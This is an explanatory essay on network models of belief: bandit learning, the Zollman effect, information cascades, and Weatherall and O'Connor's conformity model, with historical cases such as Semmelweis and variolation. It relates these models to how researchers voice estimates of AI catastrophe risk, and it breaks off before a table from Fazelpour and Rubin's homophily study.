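# Conformity pressure in network models of belief, and how it could shape the AI risk estimates people voice

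## How network models of belief work, and what conformity adds

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of connections among people affects what they come to believe. Economists, philosophers and psychologists contribute to it, mostly by building simplified mathematical or computer models of a community and seeing which beliefs spread. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) surveyed the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and found few simple laws. For example, whether more connections help a community depends on what it is trying to learn.

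In most of these models, people aim only to be right. Real people also care what their colleagues and friends think of them, so some modellers add a second aim, to match their neighbours in the network. Conformity pressure here means any reward for matching one's neighbours, or any penalty for differing from them, that has nothing to do with who is right. Such pressure could affect estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on AI sometimes give a probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called p(doom). They often give it in front of others who already have views about what a sensible number would be.

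### The bandit problem

The basic framework comes from *Learning from Neighbours*, by the economists Bala and Goyal (1998). Zollman brought it into philosophy of science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). The people in the model are the nodes of a network, and linked people, called neighbours, see each other's results.

Everyone in the network repeatedly chooses between the same two actions, whose rewards are uncertain. This is called a two-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. For example, doctors might choose between an old drug, A, which everyone knows cures half of all patients, and a new drug, B, which might do slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug she currently thinks is better to some number of patients. She then updates her belief on her own and her neighbours'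 results using Bayes' rule, the standard probability rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

Modellers represent beliefs in two ways. The richer one suits a doctor who has no fixed idea of what B's success rate could be. Weatherall's lecture slides, *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, represent her belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Roughly, a counts successes and b counts failures, each with one added. The mean of the curve, a/(a + b), is her best single guess. If she then sees k successes in n trials, her belief becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

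Suppose she starts at Beta(2, 2), so her best guess is 2/4 = 0.5. She treats ten patients with B and seven recover. Her belief becomes Beta(9, 5), with mean 9/14, or about 0.64. If a neighbour then reports four recoveries in ten, she adds those in the same way and gets Beta(13, 11), with mean 0.54. Someone who starts at Beta(200, 200) also has a best guess of 0.5, but seven recoveries in ten move her only to 0.505, because her starting belief carries as much weight as hundreds of cases.

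The simpler way assumes the doctor knows that B's rate is one of two values, say 0.501 or 0.499, but not which one. Her belief is then a single probability that B is the better drug, and she prescribes B whenever that probability is above one half.

In both versions, people learn from their neighbours' results but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. A doctor who notices a colleague sticking with the old drug, for example, does not ask what evidence led the colleague to do so. Bala and Goyal made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable.

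### Who sees whose results

Networks of the same size can look very different. Take ten people.

- In a complete network everyone has a link to everyone else, which makes 45 links.
- In a cycle the ten stand in a ring and each sees only the person on either side, so there are 10 links.
- A wheel is a cycle in which one member also has a link to all the others.
- A star has a centre with nine links and no links among the other nine, who can learn about each other only through the centre.
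- A two-clique network consists of two groups of five, each complete inside, with a single link between them (21 links in all).

Zollman simulated each network 10,000 times, with B as the better action and random starting beliefs. The cycle reached the right answer more often than the wheel, and the wheel more often than the complete network, even though everyone in the complete network has all the data. The complete network was much the fastest. He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links actually present predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links tended to succeed more often. People now call this the Zollman effect.

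A small example of his shows where it comes from. Four medical researchers give a new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better than the old one. Only the last two try it. The treatment really is better, but both get mildly unlucky results. Each result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. After all four hear both results, their probabilities are about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone is now below one half, so nobody tries the treatment again and no new evidence can correct the mistake. The chance that both researchers get such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

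In a cycle, a run of unlucky test results reaches only a couple of neighbours while people elsewhere keep testing, but in a complete network it reaches everyone at once.

Bala and Goyal had already described a more extreme case in their 1996 working version, *Learning from Neighbors*. Infinitely many people stand on a line, and each sees the person on either side, plus a "Royal Family" of five whom everybody sees. Action B succeeds with probability 0.6 if it is the better action and 0.4 if it is the worse one, and everyone starts with a belief between 0.5 and 0.69 that B is better. If B is in fact better, there is about a 1% chance (0.4 to the fifth power) that all five royals fail in the first round. Each person then sees five failures and at most three local successes, and a surplus of at least two failures is enough to push everyone's belief below one half. The whole population gives up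 on B for good, although infinitely many people have just tried it and most of them succeeded. Without the royals, the population is certain to settle on B.

Research on stomach ulcers may be a real example of this effect, as O'Connor and Weatherall (2019) describe in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*. In the early 1900s, some doctors blamed ulcers on bacteria and others on acid. In 1954, E. D. Palmer took biopsies from the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. His misleading result was so influential that researchers dropped the bacterial theory for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it, for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. We can only guess whether fewer links between researchers would have prevented this delay, and O'Connor and Weatherall say only that something like the effect was "arguably" at work.

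The effect also holds under a narrower range of conditions than it first seemed to. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings and disputed Zollman's claim that the ordering of the three networks stayed the same whatever the settings. In Zollman's simulations, B succeeded 50.1% of the time and A 50%. With ten people making 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points once B succeeded 51% of the time, and at 52.5% it was gone. It shrank in larger groups too. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

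Sparse networks help when the question is hard, meaning the options are nearly equal, the samples are small and there are few researchers. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network beat the cycle in these runs, though in many of them they saw no difference. They also doubt that withholding data is the right solution, even for hard questions. A few stubborn people who keep testing the unpopular option would provide the same benefit while everyone still sees all the evidence.

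Learning alone is still generally worse than learning in a group. According to Weatherall, a lone learner in the simple version of the model fails more than half the time, while groups succeed more than half the time at nearly all settings.

### Following others with no wish to fit in

The agents in these models have no preference for agreeing with each other, yet they nearly always end up agreeing. Bala and Goyal proved that if everyone is connected to everyone else through some chain of links, and the actions have different payoffs, then in the long run everyone chooses the same action. So agreement in a real community is poor evidence of conformity pressure.

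Social psychologists distinguish two reasons a person might go along with others. Informational influence means following people because what they do is evidence about the truth. Normative influence means following them to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Someone might pick a full restaurant over an empty one because the diners probably know something (informational) or to avoid looking odd (normative).

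Informational influence alone can mislead a whole group. Two 1992 papers showed this independently, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice, after watching those before her, is to copy them whatever her own information suggests.

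The usual illustration is an urn game that Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt devised, and The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) gives its rules. An urn holds three marbles, with a 50% chance of two red and one blue and a 50% chance of two blue and one red. Players take turns drawing a marble, looking at it privately, putting it back, and announcing a guess about the majority colour. Each draw matches the majority colour two times in three.

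Say the urn is mostly red.

1. Ana draws blue, which happens one time in three, and says "blue".
2. Ben also draws blue and says "blue".
3. Chloe draws red. She can work out that Ana and Ben both drew blue (assume that a person whose evidence is evenly split goes with her own marble). Each blue draw doubles the odds of a blue majority and each red draw halves them, so for her the odds are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 for blue. She says "blue".
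4. Dev knows that Chloe would have said "blue" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess. He is in exactly her position, and he says "blue" too.

Everybody after Dev does the same, although two in three of them draw red marbles. The chance that the first two draws are both misleading is 1/9. If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out and the game in effect starts again, which brings the total chance of a wrong cascade to 1/5.

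Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a person with evenly split evidence tosses a coin, which makes the group wrong more often. If each private signal is right with probability p, then after two people a correct cascade has formed with probability p(p + 1)/2, a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and none with probability p(1 − p). For p = 2/3 these are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9, so in the long run the group ends up in a wrong cascade about 29% of the time (2 in 7). A person who guesses from one marble and ignores everyone else is wrong 33% of the time. If 101 people showed their marbles and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand games.

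People in the queue see each other's guesses but not each other's marbles. A marble is an example of private evidence, which here means information that one person has and others can learn only if she shares it or acts on it. Neighbours in Bala and Goyal's framework share their full results, but people in a cascade share only their conclusions, and after the second person those conclusions carry no information.

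According to Zollman's 2025 survey, laboratory groups fall into cascades much as the theory predicts, but individuals follow the theory less closely. Some trust the marble they drew when they should follow the choices made before them, and their mistake helps everyone who chooses later.

### What a wish to match changes

Chloe says "blue" because she thinks blue is more likely. Her private estimate, the probability she assigns, is two in three for blue, and her voiced estimate, the one she would state if asked, is the same. Conformity pressure can make the two differ. If she has seen enough marbles to be nearly sure of red, but others in the room have said "blue" all afternoon, she might say "blue" to avoid being the odd one out, and her guess would sound the same as one she believed.

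The two cases respond to different remedies. The cascade in the urn game rests on two marbles, Ana's and Ben's, however long the queue grows. If somebody in the queue openly showed two red draws, the public evidence would be balanced, and the next person would go back to trusting her own marble. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasize this fragility and contrast it with conformity that comes from punishing deviants or from a taste for conforming, which gets harder to break the longer it lasts. Under that kind of conformity, showing more marbles to people who already privately believe "red" does little, because they didn't lack evidence.

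O'Connor and Weatherall's example is Charles Maitland, an early eighteenth-century English physician. In Turkey he helped give Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son a mild, protective case of smallpox, a practice called variolation. Back in England, he was unwilling to do it in front of his colleagues. He had presumably learned nothing in the meantime that made variolation look worse. In a separate model by O'Connor and Weatherall, each scientist's choice explicitly depends in part on a wish to match their neighbours.

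The models also suggest that the wish to conform should matter most when being wrong has little or no immediate consequence. Social pressure will not keep a group believing that cyanide is safe to drink, because the penalty for error is too quick. Believing or rejecting evolution has no practical consequences for most people, so what they profess depends largely on the people around them. By that reasoning, p(doom) estimates look vulnerable to conformity pressure. Nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction, and a person who states a badly wrong number will probably not find out for years, if ever, while listeners can react at once.

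The pressure has no built-in direction. Imagine a researcher whose private estimate is 20%, who works among people who all say "under 1%", and who says 5% when a colleague asks. Another has a private estimate of 5%, spends her evenings with people who say 50%, and says 20%. Now add a third, who also started at 5% and heard the same 50% figures, but who thought those people knew the subject better than she did and really did move to 20%. She is under informational influence only, and her voiced estimate is honest. Someone who hears "20%" from the second and from the third has no way of telling them apart. (Voiced numbers can also stray from private ones for duller reasons, such as rounding, or never having settled on a number until somebody asked.)

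## Weatherall and O'Connor's model: scientists who want to match their neighbours

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor start from Bala and Goyal's framework and give the people in it a second aim, to do what their neighbours are doing. They introduce the idea with two episodes from the history of medicine in which doctors rejected a practice that worked. The 2023 version corrects two charts.

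### Handwashing in Vienna, smallpox in London

In 1846 the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis took a post at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics for poor women. Student doctors worked in his clinic and student midwives in the other, and which one a woman went to depended on the day of the week. Childbed fever killed about 10% of patients in his clinic but only 3 to 4% in the midwives' clinic. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to his clinic were less likely to die than those who gave birth inside it.

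In March 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis's cut himself during an autopsy and died of something very like childbed fever. Semmelweis knew that the student doctors often came to the ward straight from autopsies, and he concluded that they were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands. He made them wash in a chlorinated solution, and the death rate fell sharply.

He and his students published the findings, and other physicians rejected them. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists*, an extract from a book by O'Connor and Weatherall, his critics were mostly upper-class gentlemen who took offence at the suggestion that their hands were unclean. His theory also didn't fit what they believed about disease. The hospital replaced him. He moved to a small hospital in Budapest and got deaths from childbed fever below 1% there, but the practice didn't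 spread. He later had a nervous breakdown and died in a mental hospital after guards beat him.

The other episode is Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's campaign for variolation after she came home from Turkey. English physicians were suspicious of the practice, partly because the person promoting it was a woman who had learned it from women in a non-Christian country. Even Maitland, who had seen it work on her son, hesitated.

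Maitland eventually agreed to variolate Lady Mary's daughter during the London epidemic of 1721, but he first made sure that two medical witnesses would be present (Weiss and Esparza 2015, *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*). He may have wanted them because, as Grundy (1994) explains in *Medical Advance and Female Fame*, surgeons like him ranked well below physicians, and anyone who backed the procedure could lose his career if it was discredited. When Princess Caroline, the wife of the future George II, arranged a trial on condemned prisoners at Newgate, Maitland held back again until the royal physician Hans Sloane had consulted a doctor with experience in Turkey.

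I think this sort of fear is mostly conformity pressure. A doctor might have lost his career if a patient died after variolation, but he would not have if the patient died of ordinary smallpox. Still, Maitland could also have been unsure that variolation was safe, and witnesses would have been useful to him either way.

Princess Caroline had two of her daughters variolated in April 1722. Weatherall and O'Connor say that the practice then spread swiftly among the nobility, and they attribute this to a wish to conform with a powerful figure. Grundy's research supports part of this, since a high proportion of the parents who adopted the practice early knew Lady Mary, the princess or a medical supporter. But many of them had also lost relatives to smallpox, and the princess went ahead only after trials on prisoners and orphans. Parents who copied her may have reasoned that she had good evidence,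 which would be informational influence. The practice hardly caught on outside those circles. According to *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries*, practitioners variolated only 857 people in Great Britain from 1721 to 1727, and 37 in 1728.

Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that we can't know whether conformity caused either episode. They use the episodes to motivate a model, which can be judged separately.

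### The payoff rule

The two actions, the shared results and the updating are the same as in Bala and Goyal's framework. A succeeds half the time and B does slightly better. Each scientist holds one Beta distribution for A and another for B. The means of these distributions, sA and sB, are her best guesses at the two success rates. Without conformity, she would take the action with the higher mean.

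Now let a be the number of her neighbours who did A in the last round, and b the number who did B. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b of the Beta distribution.) Let k be the conformity weight, the amount she gains for each neighbour she matches and loses for each one she doesn't. Then she expects these payoffs:

- from A: sA + k(a − b)
- from B: sB + k(b − a)

She takes B if the payoff from B is higher, that is, if sB + k(b − a) > sA + k(a − b). Moving the terms around gives

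sB − sA > 2k(a − b).

The left side is how much better she thinks B is than A. The right side is what she loses by going against her neighbours. The 2 is there because, if she switches from A to B, she loses the reward for matching the A group and also incurs a penalty for differing from them.

In most of the paper's results, B works 55% of the time, so its true advantage is 0.05. The table shows how large an advantage a scientist must perceive before she chooses B, for three values of k and three sizes of majority against her.

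| Neighbours on A minus neighbours on B | k = 0.0005 | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.18 | 1.8 |

When the conformity pressure k is 0.0005, a scientist whose nine neighbours all do A will still choose B if they think it is better by more than 0.009. A scientist who has learned B's true advantage, 0.05, therefore chooses B. When k is 0.1, having just one more neighbour doing A than B raises that threshold to 0.2, four times the true advantage. At that level of pressure, once scientists have roughly accurate beliefs, evidence determines what they do only if their neighbours are evenly split.

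People don't start out with accurate beliefs, however. In the simulations, each person's starting Beta numbers are random values between 0 and 4, so somebody might begin with a guess of 0.8 for B and 0.4 for A. Her perceived advantage is then 0.4, and at k = 0.1 she can hold out against a majority of one. As results come in, her guesses become more accurate and her perceived advantage shrinks towards 0.05, so she gives in and stops choosing B, the better option.

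A few details of the rule are arbitrary. It counts neighbours, so scientists with more links feel more pressure. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried a version that uses the percentage of neighbours instead, and found essentially the same results after rescaling k. Scientists assume their neighbours will repeat their last action, without considering whether those neighbours are conforming too.

### How ten honest doctors can get stuck

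Suppose ten doctors form a complete network, with k = 0.1, and each treats five patients per round. In the first round, each doctor follows her initial hunch, and six prescribe A while four prescribe B. Everyone sees all fifty results.

In the second round, a doctor who prescribed B sees six colleagues on A and three on B. With a difference of 3, she would need a perceived advantage above 0.6 to stay with B, and after thirty patients on A and twenty on B, practically nobody believes in an advantage that large. A doctor who prescribed A sees five colleagues on A and four on B, so she would need a perceived advantage above 0.2 to switch, which is also unlikely. Probably all ten now prescribe A. If so, each has nine neighbours on A from then on and would need a perceived advantage above 1.8 to switch. Success rates range from 0 to 1, so the advantage can't exceed 1 and no evidence could make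 any of them switch.

Their beliefs about B no longer change. If 11 of the 20 patients on B recovered, a doctor who started with Beta(3, 1) for B ends up at Beta(14, 10), a best guess of 0.58. Another who started with Beta(1, 4) ends up at Beta(12, 13), a best guess of 0.48. Both keep seeing fifty new results for A every round, and both come to think that A works almost exactly half the time. The first doctor therefore privately prefers B for the rest of her career and the second privately prefers A, although both prescribe A.

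All ten doctors shared every result honestly and updated on it correctly. There were no results for B from the second round onwards because nobody prescribed it, so asking the doctors to be more open with their data would not help. According to the extract in Behavioral Scientist, each doctor who privately believed in handwashing but didn't try it deprived her colleagues of evidence as well as her patients of clean hands.

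### Five places a group can end up

Without conformity (k = 0), a group always ends up agreeing, in both belief and behaviour, on either B or A. Conformity makes three other outcomes possible.

| Outcome | What people do | What they privately believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct Consensus | Everyone does B | Everyone thinks B is better |
| Incorrect Consensus | Everyone does A | Everyone thinks A is better |
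| Correct with Disagreement | Everyone does B | Some think A is better |
| Incorrect with Disagreement | Everyone does A | Some think B is better |
| Polarization | One subgroup does A and another does B | Beliefs may or may not match actions |

The ten doctors above ended up at Incorrect with Disagreement. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this outcome to Maitland's case, although his lasted only until 1721. In the opposite outcome, Correct with Disagreement, the group does the right thing, and some members go along with it while thinking it's a mistake.

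A whole subgroup can know that B is better and still prescribe A. Suppose six doctors all know each other and all prescribe A, and each has one friend elsewhere who prescribes B. All six see a steady stream of results for both drugs, so in time they learn that B is better by 0.05. But each also has five neighbours who prescribe A and one who prescribes B, a difference of 4. At k = 0.01, B would have to be better by 0.08 for any of them to switch, so they all keep prescribing A.

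This trap is much weaker than the one that caught the ten doctors, because the six already have enough evidence and only need one of them to go first. If one of them prescribed B for one round, each of the others would see four neighbours on A and two on B, the bar would fall to 0.04, and all five would switch in the next round.

Polarization needs groups with few links between them. In a two-clique network, suppose one group of five does A and the other does B. The doctor who links the A group to the other sees results for both and learns that B is better. But she has four neighbours on A and one on B, and at k = 0.1 the bar for her is 0.6, so she stays with A. The only results she passes on to the rest of her group are her own, which are all about A.

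I think this last step is the least realistic part of the model. Results travel only one link, so she can tell her group about B only by doing B herself. A real doctor could share the other group's paper and keep prescribing A. The model fits best where people believe data about an option only from someone they have seen try it, or where sharing the paper would itself look like taking sides.

Polarization can't last in a cycle or in a complete network. In a cycle, a person doing A at the border has one neighbour who does A and one who does B, so the social pressure cancels out. She sees results for both, eventually learns that B is better and switches, which moves the border along by one person. In a complete network, everyone is under the same pressure and sees the same data.

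### How often groups go wrong

Weatherall and O'Connor couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they simulated it, mostly with groups of ten. They varied the conformity weight from 0 to 20, B's success rate from 51% to 70%, and the number of trials per person per round from 1 to 100. Each simulation ran for 10,000 rounds, although most groups settled in far fewer than 1,000.

For the main comparison, they generated random networks in which each possible link had a 50% chance of existing, and kept only those in which a path connected every pair of people. They ran 10,016 simulations at each setting. B worked 55% of the time, and each person ran five trials per round.

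With k = 0, every group reached a real consensus, and 96% of them settled on the better action, B. With k = 0.0005, the whole group still ended up doing B in 96% of runs. With k = 0.1, the whole group did B in only 55% of runs and A in 44%, and it split in the remaining 1%. Although everyone acted alike in 99% of the runs with k = 0.1, the group reached a real consensus, right or wrong, in about 16%. So in roughly 83% of those runs, everyone acted alike but at least one member privately thought the action was wrong.

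Someone watching only these people's actions would see them match nearly every time, but would usually be wrong to conclude that the people believed the same thing. The same problem could arise with estimates of AI risk. If everyone in a research group gives about the same number, they might all believe it, or one of them might disagree but not want to stand out.

A group that cares only about matching is equally likely to settle on A or B. People start with random beliefs, and so with random actions, and the group then drifts towards whichever action happens to be more common. The higher the conformity weight, the closer a group's chance of settling on the better action gets to 50%, which is why the figure here is 55%. Many of the groups that end up on the better action therefore got there by luck.

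If that explanation is right, conformity should do more damage when there are more options. Weatherall and O'Connor tested this by adding more actions that succeed half the time, alongside one better action that succeeds 55% of the time. At k = 0.5, groups found the better action 34% of the time with three options, 25% with four and 19% with five. Picking at random would give 33%, 25% and 20%. With no conformity, groups with five options found the better action more than 88% of the time. I find this the most worrying result in the paper, since real scientists usually have more than two hypotheses to choose from, and the 55% makes conformity look less harmful than it is.

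### Which networks suffer most

At k = 0.0005 the shape of the network makes little difference, though the complete network does slightly worse than the others because of the Zollman effect. At k = 0.1 the shape makes a large difference. The whole group ends up on the better action in 87% of runs in the cycle but only 57% in the wheel, which is a cycle with a hub added.

The cycle does well because polarization can't last in it. Where two groups doing different things meet, the person on the border feels equal pressure from both sides and goes by the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor attribute the wheel's poor result to its hub, who influences everybody and is also under pressure from everybody.

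Another possible reason is that nobody's neighbours are ever evenly split in a ten-person wheel, because everyone on the rim has three neighbours and the hub has nine, both odd numbers. At k = 0.1, everyone therefore faces a bar of at least 0.2 in every round, and accurate beliefs never determine anyone's choice. The same is true of a ten-person complete network, where everyone has nine neighbours. If this explains much of the gap between 87% and 57%, then the gap depends partly on the exact number of links each person has, and real communities might not show anything like it.

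Princess Caroline helped to spread a good practice even though she looks like a hub. Weatherall and O'Connor reply that her position let her influence others without feeling much pressure from them. Links in their model always work in both directions, so it can't represent someone like her. The model also uses the same network to determine whose results scientists see and whom they want to match. Representing a scientist who reads everyone's papers but cares only about what her own department thinks would take two networks, which Weatherall and O'Connor leave to future work.

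Polarization is rare in random networks, as the 1% above shows, but it occurs in 25% to 50% of runs in two-clique networks once k is large enough. The top of that range is about what the coin-toss explanation predicts, because two cliques that settle on A or B at random and independently will differ half the time. Polarization is more common when the two actions are harder to tell apart and when people make fewer trials per round. It is also common in larger networks of 50 people where, as in many real social networks, most links are local and a few reach far away. In these networks, it becomes more common as the average number of neighbours falls from 16 to 4.

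### Bigger differences and occasional experiments

Conformity does less harm when B is much better than A, both because misleading results become rarer and because B's advantage can outweigh the payoff from conforming. Suppose k = 0.01 and a doctor has learned the true success rates. If B works 55% of the time, its advantage is 0.05. She switches to A once three more of her neighbours do A than do B, because conforming then adds 0.06 to A's relative payoff. If B works 70% of the time, its advantage is 0.2, and she does B even if all nine colleagues do A, because conforming would add only 0.18.

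Whether someone conforms depends partly on how much the difference in success rates matters to her. If she starts to care twice as much about success and no more than before about fitting in, the effect is the same as halving k. This helps explain why doctors in Vienna resisted handwashing, even though it raised a patient's chance of survival from about 90% to about 97%, a larger difference than in most of the simulations. The doctors weren't at risk themselves, and neither were their families or friends, since the patients were poor. Parents in London in 1722, however, were choosing for their own children, with smallpox in the city.

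There is a little experimental evidence that higher stakes reduce conformity. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 1996 study by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman in which people conformed less when the researchers told them the task was important and offered money for correct answers. On hard tasks, though, higher stakes made people conform more, presumably because those who were unsure relied more on others to get the answer right. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is very hard, so raising the stakes might not make people's estimates more independent.

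Weatherall and O'Connor also tried a version in which each person has a small chance, in each round, of ignoring her neighbours and doing what she believes is best. Rare experiments barely change the results, but with more frequent ones groups get stuck less often, because somebody who privately prefers B will sometimes do B and her neighbours will see the outcome. If enough members of a clique happen to try B at once, the rest may follow.

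Experiments of this kind help only while somebody still privately prefers B. A person who ignores her neighbours does what she privately prefers, so if everyone privately prefers A, everyone keeps doing A. Experimentation therefore frees groups from Incorrect with Disagreement but not from Incorrect Consensus.

When people experiment, conformity still makes groups do worse in the large majority of networks and settings. The exception is the complete network, where strong conformity combined with experimentation can beat no conformity. Without conformity, a complete network is prone to the Zollman effect. With it, people who privately prefer the unpopular action keep their view and occasionally test it, and these tests can continue long enough to show that the action is better. Having a few stubborn people in the group has a similar benefit. Conformity can also help in Zollman's 2010 model,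 where people hear only opinions and can pool what they know only by copying.

Conformity can also help a group settle on the better action sooner. Suppose three people are in a line, with the first doing B and the other two doing A. The middle person's neighbours are evenly split, so she goes by the evidence and in time switches to B. The last person's only neighbour now does B, so she will switch too unless she thinks A is better by more than 2k. Without conformity, she would have switched only after seeing enough results to convince her. In cycle networks, a higher k can cut the time a group takes to settle on the better action by 25% or more, with little effect on how often the group settles on it.

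### Strong priors and distrust

Weatherall and O'Connor claim only that a wish to conform could produce lasting polarization (a "how-possibly" result), not that it does so in any real community. They are more confident that conformity generally hurts, because they find this at almost all settings of their model and Mohseni and Williams find something similar in a different one.

Weatherall and O'Connor offer two other explanations for doctors who reject a good practice. One is that the doctors started out nearly certain it couldn't work. Suppose a Viennese physician thought there was one chance in a million that handwashing prevented childbed fever, because it contradicted everything he knew about disease, and that Semmelweis's data were a thousand times more likely if it did work than if it didn't. The data should then raise his estimate to only about one in a thousand, so he would still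 not take up handwashing, even though he took the evidence seriously and felt no pressure from anyone.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) model distrust separately in *Scientific Polarization*. Their real-world example is the dispute over Lyme disease, an infection people catch from ticks. Most physicians think a short course of antibiotics clears the infection and that any lasting symptoms have other causes. A minority believe the infection can persist, and they treat "chronic Lyme" with long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Both sides seem to want patients to get well, and both can read the same studies. But the mainstream physicians regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think industry money has biased the mainstream.

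In this model everyone sees everyone's results and nobody cares about matching. Each person assigns a single probability to B being better, and discounts another person's data more the further apart their probabilities are. They ignore the data completely once d × m reaches 1, where d is the distance between the two probabilities and m is the strength of distrust. With m = 2, they ignore anyone whose probability is at least 0.5 away from their own.

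For example, B's success rate is either 0.6 or 0.4, and Jill thinks there's a 30% chance that B is better, while Ian thinks there's a 60% chance. Ian tries B ten times, gets seven successes, and moves to 88%. If Jill trusted his data fully, she would move to 68%, but with m = 2 she moves only to 45%. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 percentage points, so she'll trust his next batch less.

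Across all the settings they tried, O'Connor and Weatherall found polarization in 50% of runs, true consensus in 40% and false consensus in 10%. They warn against taking these numbers too seriously, because the percentages depend on which settings one includes and because a single person who disagrees permanently is enough for a run to count as polarized. When m is 1 or less, lasting polarization can't occur, but distrust still slows agreement. In the runs where they compared speeds, groups with m = 1 took two or three times as long to agree as groups with no distrust.

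A community split by distrust can look like one split by conformity, with two groups doing different things and neither influencing the other. But in these models, distrust can split a group even when everyone sees everyone's data, and conformity can't. People who do A because of distrust also believe that A is better, whereas in the conformity model the doctor linked to the other group knows that it isn't.

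The remedy also depends on the cause. According to the extract in Behavioral Scientist, linking people to members of other groups should help if the cause is conformity, because under the payoff rule each new neighbour who does B makes it easier to switch to B. If the cause is distrust, new links will generally fail and might make the split worse. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that independent researchers whom both sides might trust should review the evidence.

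An anonymous survey could help tell these causes apart. The doctor linked to the other group would prescribe A but answer B. A doctor who distrusts the other group's data, or who started out nearly certain that B couldn't work, would both prescribe and answer A.

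## Like-minded groups inside a larger community

In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, a scientist wants to match everyone she is linked to and gives every neighbour's opinion equal weight. Most people, though, care more about the opinion of their own circle than about everyone else's. A close circle could protect a member who disagrees with the wider community from pressure to conform, or it could pressure its own members to conform. Two lines of modelling work bear on which happens.

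### Wanting to match only one's own group

The philosophers Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel built the first model in *Diversity, Trust, and Conformity* (2022). Each person belongs to one of two social groups, which might stand for ethnicities or student fraternities. Membership has no connection with what anyone knows. People face the usual choice between A and B, and they see results from all their neighbours, whichever group those neighbours belong to. The value a person puts on an option is

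(1 − κ) × p + κ × (members of her own group who chose it last round ÷ everyone in her circle)

Here p is her own estimate of the option's success rate, and her circle is her neighbours plus herself. The conformity weight κ (kappa) runs from 0, where only the evidence matters, to 1, where only popularity matters.

Because the top of the fraction counts only her own group while the bottom counts everybody, outsiders make the fraction smaller whatever they choose. Fazelpour and Steel based this on experiments in which people conformed less in mixed groups even when the outsiders didn't voice dissent. One suggested reason is that people get more annoyed when a member of their own group disagrees with them, so a dissenter in a mixed group expects less trouble. The rule uses a share of the circle rather than the headcount Weatherall and O'Connor use, because in experiments the pressure to conform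 stops growing once the majority passes a certain size.

Suppose ten doctors all know each other and all prescribed A last round. A works 50% of the time and B 51%. One doctor has learned this, so she sees an advantage of 0.01 for B. If all ten belong to one group, she feels pressure from all the others to conform by prescribing A, but if they form two groups of five, she feels it only from her own group. The table shows how big an advantage she would need to see before she tried B, for three of the κ values that Fazelpour and Steel simulated.

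| κ | Ten doctors in one group | Two groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00625 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 0.0125 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

At the lowest κ she tries B with or without the other group, and at the highest she never does. The other group's presence changes whether she tries B only in the middle row.

The simulations followed a similar pattern. Fazelpour and Steel ran complete networks of ten people, either all from one group or split 1–9, 3–7 or 5–5. Conformity made every group do worse. When κ was small, the mixed groups settled on the better action more often than the uniform ones, and a single outsider was enough to produce this benefit. People who privately preferred B were more willing to try it, and everyone then saw the results.

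When κ was larger, the uniform groups did better, because the mixed ones tended to split along group lines. Weatherall and O'Connor's complete networks can't stay split, but here the two groups feel different pressures. If five doctors do A and the other five do B, then at κ = 0.025 each doctor in the A group needs to see that B has an advantage of 0.013 before she'll switch. She knows from all ten doctors' results that B's advantage is 0.01, so she stays with A.

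In the model, mixing helps only when the pressure to conform is slight. The model also leaves out status and power, and it gives everyone the same κ. In Fazelpour and Steel's other simulation, by contrast, people discount data from the other group, which changes what they believe. Moderate distrust helped complete networks in that simulation by slowing the spread of misleading results.

### When the groups keep to themselves

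In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else, but people in real communities mostly form links with others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Fazelpour and Rubin (2022), in *Diversity and homophily in social networks*, applied the same conformity rule to networks of 40 people, 20 from each group. They kept the number of links about the same and varied only how much more likely links were within groups than between them.

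Each person in these networks has about 12 neighbours. If links form at random, about 6 of those neighbours belong to her own group. If links within a group are eight times as likely as links between groups, about 10 neighbours do, so she has few outsiders around her to weaken the pressure to conform.

The table gives the share of runs that ended with everyone choosing the better action. The figures come from Fazelpour and Rubin's longer preprint, *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*.

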